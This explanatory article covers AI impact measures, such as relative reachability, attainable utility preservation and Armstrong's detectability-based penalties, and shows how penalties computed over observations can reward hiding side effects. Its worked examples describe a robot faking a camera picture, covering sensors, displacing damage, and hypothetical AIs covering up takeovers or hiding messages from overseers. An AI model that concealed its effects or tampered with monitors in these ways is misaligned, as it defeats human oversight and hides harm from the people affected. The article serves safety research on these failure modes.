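# Impact measures over observations and over world states, and the incentive to hide effects

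## What is an impact measure, and what can it be computed from?

An impact measure is a number that expresses how much an AI agent has changed the world. It is meant to prevent side effects, which are changes the agent causes that its task did not call for. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers subtract the impact measure from the reward the agent earns for its task, so the agent has reason to choose the less disruptive of two ways to do a job.

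The standard example of an unwanted side effect comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward makes it indifferent to everything in the room except the box. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to foresee and penalize every such disruption.

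The list of forbidden harms also has to grow with the agent's abilities. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) gives the example of an AI that is meant to cure a patient's cancer and could technically do so by killing her and destroying all her cells. If killing is forbidden, a more powerful system could still imprison people or take away their happiness and liberty to achieve its goal. A general penalty on change would make the list unnecessary. It might also carry over from one job to the next, as Amodei and colleagues noted, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture.

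Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, justify penalizing change as such on the grounds that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A penalty on large changes therefore roughly approximates what people want left alone. But Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who developed several of these measures, told the podcast AXRP in 2021 that a useful measure probably needs some information about human preferences. She hoped "low impact" would still be easier to specify than everything people value.

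Language-model agents now cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (both since superseded), on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the benchmark counted any change the model made before asking for clarification. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. In one typical failure, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email and the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket. To count such cases, the benchmark's designers had to specify the permitted changes for each task, which a general penalty for side effects is meant to make unnecessary.

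### The formula and its parts

Armstrong and Levinstein wrote the agent's overall utility as

U = u − μR

where u is the utility of the task, R is the impact, and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They wanted u to have an upper bound that the agent can approach without much difficulty, and R to have none. Otherwise the agent could accept an enormous R in exchange for an even larger u. Later papers often write β or λ for the weight and subtract the penalty at every time step.

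The weight also serves to separate side effects from intended ones. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) contrast the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. As an invented example, suppose the agent loses 10 points for each object it breaks. A short cut that breaks the vase to save 1 point of time is then not worth taking, while an omelette worth 100 points justifies breaking two eggs. R does not distinguish eggs from vases, so the difference comes from the size of the task reward. If μ is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent ignores the penalty. In the interview, Krakovna suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful, a procedure she called ad hoc.

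*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) divides R into a baseline, which is the situation used for comparison; a measure of how far the agent's result deviates from that baseline; and a model that predicts what actions do. The model is necessary because the baseline is usually a situation that never happened and so has to be estimated. The model also limits the penalty to consequences that the agent could foresee. Lifting a finger may change the weather a year later, but no useful measure can penalize the agent for that.

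To measure the deviation, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables (such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange) and comparing their probable values with the AI switched on and switched off. Later proposals compare what remains possible. Relative reachability penalises making states of the world harder to reach, and attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Whatever the formula, the measured impact depends on how the designer describes the world. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is either a constant environment or a constantly changing one, depending on the description.

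Three baselines recur in this literature, each with a known fault.

The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. A measure that uses this baseline penalizes the agent for changes that people or nature cause, so it encourages the agent to interfere. In a small simulated restaurant that Krakovna and colleagues built, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and an agent with this baseline has a reason to push the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it.

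The initial-inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Its flaw is that it can encourage offsetting, in which the agent undoes the effects of its task. If the task is to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, the vase breaks in the baseline, so after collecting its reward the agent can lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues liken offsetting to covering one's tracks, but unlike concealment, offsetting actually undoes the change.

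The stepwise-inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. It removes the motive for offsetting, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it penalizes each effect once and does not penalize inaction. In its simplest form, though, it misses delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen from both the actual situation and the baseline if the agent did nothing more. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), which Krakovna posted under the forum name Vika, describes a problem that remains. If an agent opens the front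 door to go shopping, the open door becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

Both inaction baselines also assume that doing nothing is safe, which is false for an agent driving a car on a highway.

### States, observations and beliefs

The papers above mostly define their measures using a Markov decision process (MDP). In this mathematical model, the world is in some state s at each step, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The model assumes that the agent observes the full state. In the set-up of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent "receives the state" at every step, so a penalty can compare s with a baseline state without first inferring s from observations.

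A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that convenience. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought this model from operations research into AI. The world still has a state s, but the agent receives only an observation o, such as a camera picture, and different states can produce the same o. A picture of a closed cupboard looks the same whether the vase inside is whole or in pieces. What the agent has to go on is its history h, the sequence of all its observations and actions so far. From the history it can form a belief b, which assigns to each state the probability that the world is in it:

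b(s) = Pr(s | h)

After each action, the agent updates b in two steps. It first uses its model of the world to predict which states the action could lead to, then reweights those states by how likely each makes the new observation. Suppose a robot bumps into the cupboard, and its model gives a 30% chance that the knock broke the vase. Its microphone detects a crash 80% of the time when a vase breaks and, because of other noises, 5% of the time when none does. If the microphone detects a crash, the probability that the vase is broken rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.035), or about 87%.

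Outside simulators, the agent is almost always in this second position. *A Survey on Complex Tasks for Goal-Directed Interactive Agents* (2024) finds that full observability is rare in realistic tasks and mostly limited to small synthetic worlds and games such as chess. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats deployed software agents as working under partial observability. This is because a robot perceives the world through sensors, which cover only part of it and make errors, and no instrument directly measures "the state of the office". Amodei and colleagues showed how this affects rewards with the example of a designer who wants a clean office but ends up rewarding the robot according to how many messes it sees.

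Some software is an exception, because whoever runs it can read its entire state. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on replicas of workplace services such as Slack and Google Calendar, where the entire state is a database. A checking program compares copies of the tables from before and after the task, ignoring fields such as timestamps. Any other change that the task does not explain counts as a side effect and fails the run. The agent cannot read the tables directly and works only from its requests and the replies. The checker's record covers only the tables its designers chose to model, and they treat notifications, for instance, as irrelevant.

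An evaluator can find more harm when it has access to the state as well as the record of an agent's behaviour. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had one language model judge whether agents had done harm, using either the record of what the agent did and said or read-only access to the environment afterwards. In two test environments, the record alone exposed 53% of the confirmed harms, and the two verdicts together exposed 94%. The judge with access to the environment also missed some harms. It missed a keystroke logger because the effect was delayed until after the check, and it missed a deletion because, without a copy of the earlier state as a baseline, it could not distinguish a deleted file from one that had never existed.

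### Four inputs to a penalty

An impact measure for an agent under partial observability can take its input from four main sources. To see how they differ, suppose that in the example of the robot and the cupboard, the knock did break the vase.

A penalty on observations compares the sensor readings with what they would have been under the baseline. If the sensor is a camera, its picture of the closed cupboard is the same in both cases, so the penalty is zero.

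A penalty on a learned representation uses a trained network to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, then compares those numbers. The same picture gives the same numbers, so the penalty is again zero. This approach is attractive because the network may discard trivial details. Krakovna suggested in the interview that an agent trained on household tasks would come to represent objects such as vases somewhere in its network, and that designers could define the measure over those features. She wanted the description to be as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. However, if the network discards a feature, the penalty doesn't measure changes in it.

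A penalty on beliefs compares the agent's probabilities with those it would hold under the baseline. The robot now believes the vase is probably broken, so the penalty is large even though the camera picture is unchanged. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula is such a penalty. For each possible setting of their variables, it compares the probability of that setting given that the AI is on with the probability given that it is off, and R is the largest gap. The variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, don't have to be measured, because R is the AI's own best estimate.

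A penalty on modelled world states uses a model with variables that stand for things in the world, such as the condition of the vase. It calculates the change in each possible world and averages these changes, weighted by each world's probability. For the cupboard this gives much the same answer as a penalty on beliefs, but the two penalties can differ. For example, suppose someone tosses a coin and will throw the vase away if it lands heads, and a robot turns the coin over without looking. The vase has an even chance of surviving with or without the robot, so the two beliefs match and a penalty on the difference between them is zero. But in every possible world, the robot has reversed whether the vase survives. Measuring that effect requires knowing how the same toss would have turned out without the robot. Krakovna had this difficulty when her own measure involved chance events. She could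 hold the random numbers fixed in a simulator, but she did not see how to do the same in the real world.

A modelled state is still not the true state. In a comment on TurnTrout's 2019 post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, John Wentworth observed that an agent's utility is a function of variables in its world model, and that these need not correspond to anything real. For example, people who believe in ghosts can care how happy the ghosts are. A penalty on modelled world states therefore protects the vase only as far as the model has a variable for it and keeps that variable accurate.

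### Predicting the penalty or measuring it

The timing and source of the penalty also matter. In one arrangement, a fixed device inspects the outcome after the agent acts and subtracts a penalty from the reward. The device may be a camera with a program behind it or a database comparison like the one in *Agent-Diff*. Such a device is itself part of the world. Amodei and colleagues stress that any reward "must be computed somewhere", in a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent with enough freedom of action could in principle tamper with it. The agent has time to do so between its action and the measurement.

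The agent can instead predict its impact before acting. It runs its model forward for each action it is considering, estimates how much the world would change, and penalises the action accordingly. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* does this one action at a time, subtracting the estimated value of doing nothing from the estimated value of acting. Vika describes a version that computes a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's whole policy with a rollout of inaction. This requires a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts alone require only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing. Amodei and colleagues suggested using such lookahead against tampering, because the agent's current reward function can penalise a plan to replace it but has no effect once the agent has replaced it.

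An agent facing a fixed device also makes predictions, but it predicts the number the device will report. Amodei and colleagues' cleaning robot, for example, can improve its score by shutting its eyes if it scores its plans by the messes it expects its camera to register, but not if it scores them by the messes it expects to remain in the office. Scoring by the predicted world removes the camera from the calculation but relies on the agent's world model. In a footnote on Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal, Naiff and Goel add the condition that the agent must not tamper with its own world model to cheat itself.

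## When does a penalty on observed change reward hiding the change?

An agent penalised for observed changes can avoid the penalty by doing less damage or by hiding the damage from the sensors. The penalty gives it no reason to prefer the honest option, so its choice depends on how much other reward it would lose with each, as a small invented example shows.

### The vase and the camera

A robot earns 10 points for pushing a box across a room to a target, where a pressure plate detects its arrival. The penalty is based on a wall camera's picture, which a program reduces to five features: the condition of a vase, a lamp, a chair, a rug and a mirror. After the robot has finished and left the camera's view, the program compares these features with what they would have been in the picture if the robot had done nothing, and subtracts 3 points for each one that differs. The robot can predict all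 of this and picks the plan with the highest total.

The shortest path runs straight through the vase, which leaves four plans:

- The robot can go round the vase. The detour costs 2 points' worth of time and changes nothing in the picture, so the robot nets 8.
- It can break the vase in full view. One feature differs, so it nets 7.
- It can break the vase and throw a cloth over the camera. The cloth takes only 0.5 points of effort, but a black picture differs from the expected one in all five features. The penalty is 15 and the net is −5.5.
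- It can break the vase and fix a photograph of the undamaged room over the lens. This takes 1 point of effort. The picture matches the expected one, so there is no penalty and the robot nets 9.

The best plan is to break the vase and use the photograph to hide the damage. If there were no photograph, the penalty would work as intended, because taking care not to break the vase would score one point more than breaking it openly.

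Now suppose the program could count the objects that have actually changed, including the camera. Care still nets 8 and open breakage 7. The cloth plan now leaves two changed objects, the vase and the covered camera, so it nets 10 − 0.5 − 6 = 3.5. The photograph plan also leaves two and nets 3, so care scores highest. Even if the program didn't count the camera, the cloth would net 6.5 and the photograph 6, both worse than breaking the vase openly, because hiding the breakage takes effort and doesn't reduce a penalty on actual changes.

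The cloth plan fails in the original version only because the program counts a black picture as five changes. A programmer might well decide that a black picture carries no information and should count as no change. The cloth plan would then net 9.5, making the crudest way to evade the penalty the highest-scoring one.

| Plan | Penalty on the picture | Same, but blank readings count as no change | Penalty on actual changes |
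|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Break it openly | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Break it, cover the camera | −5.5 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Break it, fake the picture | 9 | 9 | 3 |

One repair is to treat a blocked view as itself a violation. A reader suggested this in reply to Armstrong's *A toy model of the control problem* (2015), in which a robot pushes a block in front of a surveillance camera so that it can misbehave unobserved. The reader's rule would end the run as soon as anything obstructs the camera's line of sight. This would catch a cloth over the camera if the program can recognise an obstruction, but a good photograph placed in front of the camera would look like an unobstructed view.

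### The condition for hiding to pay

The example generalises easily. Let c be the cost of care, h the cost of hiding, and μ the price of each feature that differs. Let k be the number of features that differ after open damage, and m the number that differ after the agent has tried to hide it. If every plan earns the same task reward, hiding is the best plan when

h + μm < μk and h + μm < c

The penalty rewards hiding when the effort of hiding, plus the penalty on any visible change the hiding itself causes, is less than both the penalty for open damage and the effort of taking care. The photograph meets this condition because its total is 1, which is less than both 3 and 2. The cloth's total is 15.5, so it fails both comparisons unless blank readings carry no penalty.

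Hiding damage can never improve the agent's score if the attempt disturbs as many features as the damage did, because the agent spends effort without reducing the penalty. The incentive to hide depends as much on the effort of avoiding damage as on the penalty. If the detour lowered the robot's score by 0.5 instead of 2, the robot would score 9.5 by taking it and would leave the camera alone. A designer can remove the incentive in this room by clearing a wider path round the vase, or by mounting the camera where the robot can't reach it.

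Raising μ, the penalty per changed feature, does nothing to deter a perfect fake, though it is the more tempting remedy. A perfect fake has m = 0, so μ disappears from the left-hand side of both conditions. The robot scores 9 with the photograph whether the penalty is 3 points per changed feature or 3,000. In a room without photographs, the robot breaks the vase openly when μ is below 2 and takes the detour when μ is above 2. With a photograph available, it breaks the vase openly when μ is below 1 and uses the photograph to hide the break when μ is above 1, so it never takes the detour.

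This also undermines the practice of tuning the weight until the agent behaves well. A designer who judges behaviour by the camera record will see breakages stop once μ passes 1, and may conclude that the penalty is working.

A heavier penalty helps when the fake is unreliable, but it doesn't deter reliable hiding. Suppose the photograph falls off one time in ten before the program takes its reading, exposing the broken vase. The expected penalty is then 0.1μ, so at the original μ the robot nets 8.7 on average and still prefers the fake. Once μ exceeds 10, it prefers the detour. But the same increase in μ makes a better fake more valuable. If using tape lowers the robot's score by 0.5 points but is certain to hold the photograph in place, the robot nets 8.5 at any μ and again prefers the fake to the detour.

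Replacing the penalty with a limit doesn't help either. Amodei and colleagues mention giving an agent a limited "budget" of impact. If the budget allows no changed features in the picture, the robot can't break the vase openly, but the photograph uses none of the budget and still scores 9, against 8 for the detour.

The baseline can also change the result. Under the stepwise-inaction baseline, which compares each action with skipping only that action, the robot is penalized once for covering the camera. From then on, the picture is black whether or not the robot breaks anything, so later damage adds no penalty. Suppose the robot has a series of jobs, each with a shortcut that breaks something and a detour that lowers its score by 2 points. Doing eight jobs carefully scores 64 points. Covering the camera at the start and taking every shortcut scores 80 − 15.5 = 64.5. Covering the camera therefore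 scores higher over eight jobs if nobody removes the cloth, even though it scores much lower over one.

The same difficulty in choosing a penalty weight arose in an early discussion of powerful AI systems. Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) describes an AI that builds a paperclip inside a box, which a bomb later destroys. The penalty compares the probabilities of events after the explosion with and without the AI's work. One reader pointed out that the AI might demolish or subvert any sensors in the box, because news of the paperclip could escape and affect later events. Another described a "cover-up AI" that makes the paperclip and then quietly takes over the universe so that nobody finds out about either. This reader argued that a stronger penalty would make such a plan less likely to pass but would also block useful work, since a useful product changes the future too.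 A weaker penalty might let both through.

Armstrong replied that the penalty used the AI's own predictions, so a takeover would add to the penalty even if no human could detect it. The reader answered that the AI could know about the difference and accept it, as long as the measured penalty stayed small. The designer of the vase robot could not use Armstrong's defence, because that robot's penalty is based on what a camera records and does not depend on the robot's knowledge that the vase is broken.

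### Concealment, sensor tampering and displacement

The photograph is one of several ways to keep a penalty low while doing damage. Each way requires something different of the agent, and a defence against one may not work against another.

*Concealment* means acting so that a change goes undetected. The robot can do this without touching the camera. It could stand the broken vase back up with the missing piece facing the wall, or replace it with a cheap copy. It would need to know what the camera can distinguish and from which angle, and be dexterous enough to arrange the scene. Taylor and colleagues (2016) give a similar example in which designers train a system to put food in a room, using a camera, a scale and a human observer. The system might instead make an object that weighs the right amount and looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the human are. The training data would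 not distinguish this from putting real food in the room.

*Sensor tampering* means blocking, moving or feeding false input to the sensors. It is often used to conceal effects, but it changes the sensor's readings without changing the scene. The agent has to know where the readings come from and be able to reach the lens, the cable or the software. Blocking requires little else, but faking also requires the agent to know what the reading would have been under the baseline, which is simple for a still room and harder for a busy one. For example, a photograph taken at noon no longer matches the baseline when the sun goes down or someone walks past the window. A clock in the camera's view would therefore make faking harder, though a robot that could feed the camera a computed video would soon get around it.

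*Displacement* means achieving the task by changing things that the measure does not represent. The floor is not among the five features, so if the robot can squeeze past the vase by dragging the box on its corner, it can gouge the floorboards and still net the full 10. It does this without hiding anything or interfering with the camera. Displacement requires the least of the agent, which needs no knowledge of the camera or access to it, only a plan whose damage falls outside the list. Any thorough search for the highest score will favour such plans. Measuring the true condition of the same five objects would make the photograph useless but would not protect the floor.

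How much an agent must model to hide a change also depends on how it chooses its actions. In Armstrong's toy model, a robot that plans ahead needs a model of the camera and of the agent that reacts to it. A robot that learns by trial and error needs neither, because it can find the blocking move by chance and repeat it if it is rewarded. A reader objected that somebody would presumably notice the robot learning before it had mastered the trick. That is plausible if people watch the training directly, but less so if they rely on the camera.

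### Side effects that the agent cannot observe

A side effect may be missing from the readings even when the agent has not hidden it. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, classify side effects as fully observable, partially observable or unobserved by the agent. Which category an effect belongs to depends mainly on the agent's sensors and on how it represents the state of the world. An agent that represents only what its task requires may be unable to register the damage it does.

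For such effects, the condition for hiding holds from the start. The agent makes no effort to hide the damage and the damage changes no feature, so h and m are both zero, and the agent has no reason to take even a little care to avoid it. The result resembles successful concealment, although the agent has hidden nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues collected incidents that include a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. The robot may have been doing its job well, judged by the information it had.

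Saisubramanian and colleagues also distinguish observing an effect from recognising it as a side effect. A robot may detect a scratch it left on a wall but have no information that people mind scratches. A general penalty on change would still penalise the scratch, but not an effect that is missing from the observations being compared.

Their survey compares ten methods for avoiding side effects and lists five, including relative reachability, as suited to observable side effects. It lists the others, including AUP, as methods for which observability does not matter. But it adds that AUP also assumes a state representation good enough to calculate deviations, and so does not apply directly where that representation differs from the environment.

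People can report damage that the agent's sensors miss. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method from their earlier work in which the agent may observe a side effect only through a penalty, which a feedback mechanism sets in proportion to the effect's severity. The agent can then learn to avoid the side effect, and may only need to observe the conditions that lead to it. But the penalty now depends on what the feedback provider can detect, so the agent may still be rewarded for hiding side effects from that provider.

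Such feedback is harder to use under partial observability, because the agent has to attach each report to a belief instead of an exact state. Suppose a robot bumps into a closed cupboard every day and each time holds the same belief about whether something broke inside. A person who opens the cupboard will report damage on some days and none on others. The robot then has conflicting reports for the same belief, and Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that its sensitivity to side effects will depend on how it combines them.

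### Low impact as undetectability

Armstrong and Levinstein nevertheless proposed defining low impact as being hard to detect, as one of several possible definitions. Their example is a person who lived in 19th-century London and left no surviving record. If we cannot tell from all the evidence available today whether this person existed, they probably had very little impact. An AI would likewise have low impact if nobody could later tell whether it had ever been switched on.

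To make this precise, they suppose that a signal switches the AI on after passing through a noisy wire, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the event that the AI comes on X, and the event that it stays off ¬X. Let b be background information about the world before that moment, and let g be events in a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years later. The definition uses two probability estimators. P′ is the AI's own, with its practical limits. P is an ideal version without those limits, and the AI uses P′ to estimate what P would conclude. Writing E′ for an expectation calculated with P′, they first propose

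R = E′( |P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)| )

and ask for R to be zero. In other words, the AI should expect that an ideal reasoner would find the future equally likely with the AI on or off.

Armstrong and Levinstein saw that this may demand too much. An ideal reasoner with access to the whole slice might always detect the AI, however little it did. They therefore ask how much evidence the reasoner would need. Let g^ρ be a random sample containing a proportion ρ of all the data in the slice. Their revised R is

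R = the smallest ρ for which E′( P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b) ) > 10, or the same ratio turned upside down exceeds 10

The ratio measures how much better one hypothesis explains the sample than the other, and the paper calls the threshold of 10 somewhat arbitrary. The reasoner can detect an AI that reorganises the planet from a tiny sample, because such an AI leaves traces everywhere, but must search much more of the data to detect one that changes little and leaves few traces.

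#### The sign of the formula

This R is larger when the AI is harder to detect, which is the wrong direction for a penalty. The AI's overall utility is u − μR, so a larger R lowers it. Suppose a millionth of the data is enough to detect a conspicuous AI, but detecting a discreet one takes a tenth. With μ = 100, the conspicuous AI loses 0.0001 points and the discreet one loses 10. Taken literally, the formula rewards the AI for having conspicuous effects everywhere. Armstrong and Levinstein keep the same direction when they adapt the formula to exempt the AI's intended output.

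The surrounding text makes it clear that Armstrong and Levinstein meant the opposite, and one easy fix is to use 1/R − 1 as the penalty. This is zero when the reasoner needs all the data, 9 for the discreet AI, and 999,999 for the conspicuous one. It also has no upper limit, a property they wanted any penalty to have, whereas 1 − R could never exceed 1. If even the complete data would not reach the threshold, the penalty should be zero.

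Earlier versions of the idea have the right sign. In Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI* (2013), the AI chooses the action a that maximises

E′(U | a) − λ E′( P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B) | a )

where U is here the task utility alone, B is the background information, and S is the data in the future slice, which depends on a. The AI pays more as S becomes stronger evidence that it was on. For example, suppose a certain trace turns up half the time if the AI was on and a tenth of the time if it was off. The ratio is 5 when the trace is present and about 0.56 when it is absent, so the AI expects an average of about 2.8. If the trace were equally likely either way, the average would be 1, which is the lowest value possible when the AI's expectations agree with those of the ideal reasoner.

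Armstrong (2014), in *Reduced impact in practice*, introduced a test of impact based on random sampling, developed with Eliezer Yudkowsky. It compares an AI that maximises paperclips with a harmless program that computes the digits of *e* in a similar shielded room and is then deleted. The AI has low impact if a superintelligence sampling the world 50 years later would need as much data to tell whether the AI had been on as to tell whether the harmless program had. An unrestrained paperclip maximiser would fail because there would be paperclips everywhere.

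Armstrong also noticed that the AI could cheat by taking over the universe and broadcasting everywhere whether the harmless program had been running. The program would then be as easy to detect as the AI, so the AI would pass without being discreet. Armstrong suggested counting only evidence about the program that is not also evidence about the AI, and said the point needed more thought.

#### Why the observer has to be ideal

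With the sign corrected, the measure penalises detection, so its effect depends on who is trying to detect the AI. *Reduced impact AI* rules out human examiners because the AI might be able to hide its impact from them, or there might be no humans left. Instead, the AI estimates what a hypothetical, far more capable version of itself would conclude from the data.

In the vase example, if the camera is the only sensor, one photograph is enough to hide the damage. If a microphone also records the crash and a scale under the rubbish bin registers the shards, the robot has to fake three readings. If faking each reading takes 1 point off its score, the robot loses 3 points and ends with 7, so the detour scores higher. But if a more capable robot loses only 0.5 points per reading, it ends with 8.5, and hiding the damage scores higher again. Taylor and colleagues argue more generally that ever more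 elaborate sensors are unlikely to be enough for highly capable systems, since such a system may find a way to fool all of them at once.

In the limiting case, the observer is ideal and has all the evidence. To escape detection, the robot would have to remove every trace of the broken vase, and then every trace of that removal, including the glue on the lens and the missing sheet of photographic paper. By then it would have come close to restoring the room, so hiding a lasting change from such an observer is nearly as hard as undoing it.

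Greater intelligence alone would not give an observer this advantage. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that produces pictures of cats and could hide encrypted messages in their least significant bits, which would look random anyway. An overseer without the key has no effective way to find the messages, even if it is more intelligent than the system. The ideal observer can find them only because it has practically unlimited computing time, which no actual overseer has, and could try every key.

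One reader of *Reduced impact AI* suggested a more extreme case, in which an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back before the examination. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to recreate the art and engineering of the missing decades, make new people with false memories, and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. It could surround the solar system with mirrors to stop the light, but then it would have to hide the mirrors. Armstrong suggested making the data more precise further from Earth, so that escaping light would reveal what the AI had done.

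The reader still had doubts, pointing out that the AI might let a comet break up into a cloud of dust that screened Earth from the rest of the universe. Both agreed that examining a longer period, such as all of years 50 to 60, would help. This would make a last-minute restoration harder to sustain, but it still would not directly measure harm that began and ended before year 50.

Some effects also matter even if they leave no trace. Armstrong mentions in passing that an undetectable AI could make people's deaths more pleasant. By the same reasoning, it could make them more painful, and the penalty would be zero if no evidence survived for 50 years. The lack of any record of a past Londoner is better evidence that the Londoner had no important influence on the present than that nothing important happened to the people they met.

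Armstrong needs the data about the future to be somewhat noisy, because in a deterministic universe a perfect record would reveal the past completely and no AI could ever pass the test. But noise can also hide changes. The later sampling formula eases this problem by measuring how much evidence is needed for detection, so an AI that can't avoid leaving some traces still has a reason to leave fewer.

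The AI relies only on its own limited estimate of what the ideal observer would find. If the vase robot doesn't know that breaking porcelain leaves fine dust on the rug, it won't expect the ideal observer to find any, and it may judge a cover-up complete when it isn't.

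## Why was attainable utility preservation defined over observations, and how can it be cheated?

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP) in 2018 and chose to define it over only the agent's actions and observations. The vase robot's penalty compared two pictures, so the robot could fake a match with one photograph. AUP instead measures changes in how well the agent could pursue many other goals, called auxiliary utilities, each scored on what the agent would do and observe. Turner expected this to be much harder to fake, because taking over a factory or losing an arm changes how well an agent can pursue almost any goal. But Daniel Demski had described a way to fake it before Turner published the proposal.

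### Turner's case against world states

Turner's first objection to world states was practical. To use relative reachability in a real building, a robot has to turn its observations into probabilities over possible physical worlds, which requires a fixed inventory of what the world contains. It also needs a second set of probabilities for the world in which it did nothing, a distance between states so that a moved chair counts for less than a burned house, and a way to weight the states that matter. If the robot later learns that its inventory was wrong, the designer may have to start again. AUP requires only a model that predicts the next observation from past ones, which any planning agent needs anyway.

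The distance between states is particularly hard to define well. Turner imagines having to either rotate a shell of distant, permanently unreachable stars or ruin the Earth while sparing what one person needs to survive. Relative reachability assigns the rotation the maximum impact, because no state that was reachable before can be reached afterwards. A person would say that ruining the Earth is far worse, since the rotation doesn't affect anything they could ever do.

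In his 2019 post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, Turner argues more generally that impact happens to agents and not to the world. He asks the reader to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus without knowing what anything is made of, and predicts that it would feel just as important as it does to someone who knows about atoms. If impact depended on the world's contents, he argues, our sense of it should depend on what we think those contents are. He also lists counterexamples to the rule that impact means changing what objects are, including losing one's keys, failing a critical exam and losing one's sight. Something physical changes in each case, but the change matters because of what the person can no longer do.

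These examples concern a person's ability to get what they want, whereas AUP measures the agent's ability to pursue goals that may have nothing to do with people. Turner assumed in 2018 that the agent's ability would be a good proxy for ours. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, later separated the theory from the method. In the theory, an action's impact on you is the change in how much utility you could attain, as measured by your own true utility function. The method has to approximate this without knowing that function. So a reader can accept Turner's account of the bonus and still doubt that a penalty on the agent's observations protects people.

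#### Is AUP "about state"?

Other researchers kept treating AUP as a measure of changes to the world, and Turner wrote that probably no more than ten people understood why it wasn't. Krakovna, for instance, worried that randomly chosen auxiliary utilities would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Turner replied that the version of AUP he proposed for the real world does not reward states. In a Markov decision process, the penalty depends on states, but only because the agent observes them directly. He compared AUP to a calculator, whose output depends on the physical state of the solar system even though the calculation isn't about the solar system.

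Krakovna asked whether this meant the agent would receive the same penalty whatever state it was in. Shah said it would not, because an agent that moves to a state where it has taken over the world becomes far more able to achieve almost anything, and so receives a large penalty. He understood Turner to be claiming that one can explain AUP's main effects without mentioning states, even though the penalty varies with them. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, objected to the name, suggesting that if AUP does not restrict effects on the world, it would be better to call it a technique for regularising optimisation.

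In Krakovna's eventual account, the physical state of the world produces observations, the designer groups observations that count as the same, and the measure applies to the groups. Suppose the designer's description only records whether there is a vase in the room. Refining it to separate blue vases from green ones doesn't change a utility for having a vase. But if the designer draws random utilities from the finer description, some will reward only blue vases, so the penalty for painting a vase will change. Krakovna concluded that AUP and a suitable version of relative reachability are equally independent of the description. Both need the coarsest description that still separates everything people care about.

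This seems to me to weaken Turner's practical argument, because somebody still has to choose that description.

The measure can be cheated because every layer above the physical world depends on the observations. A change to the world that doesn't alter the observations cannot affect the penalty.

### The 2018 definition

In Turner's definition, a utility function u assigns each history of actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The action ∅ means doing nothing. If people switch the agent off, its observations end and every utility function assigns 0 from then on.

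The attainable utility Q(u, a) is the best expected score for u that the agent could get over the next m steps after taking action a. To calculate it, the agent considers each observation that might follow a, picks the best next action for u in each case, and repeats this until it has looked m steps ahead. It then averages the final scores, weighted by the probabilities in its predictive model. The agent only calculates how well it could do on u, without actually pursuing it.

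The penalty for an action compares these values with what they would be after doing nothing:

Penalty(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(u)) × |Q(u, ∅) − Q(u, a)|

The sum covers every computable utility function u, and ℓ(u) is the length of the program that describes it, so simple goals count for more than complicated ones. Because of the absolute value, the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. It might lose ability by using up resources or closing off an option, and might gain it by acquiring power that would serve almost any goal.

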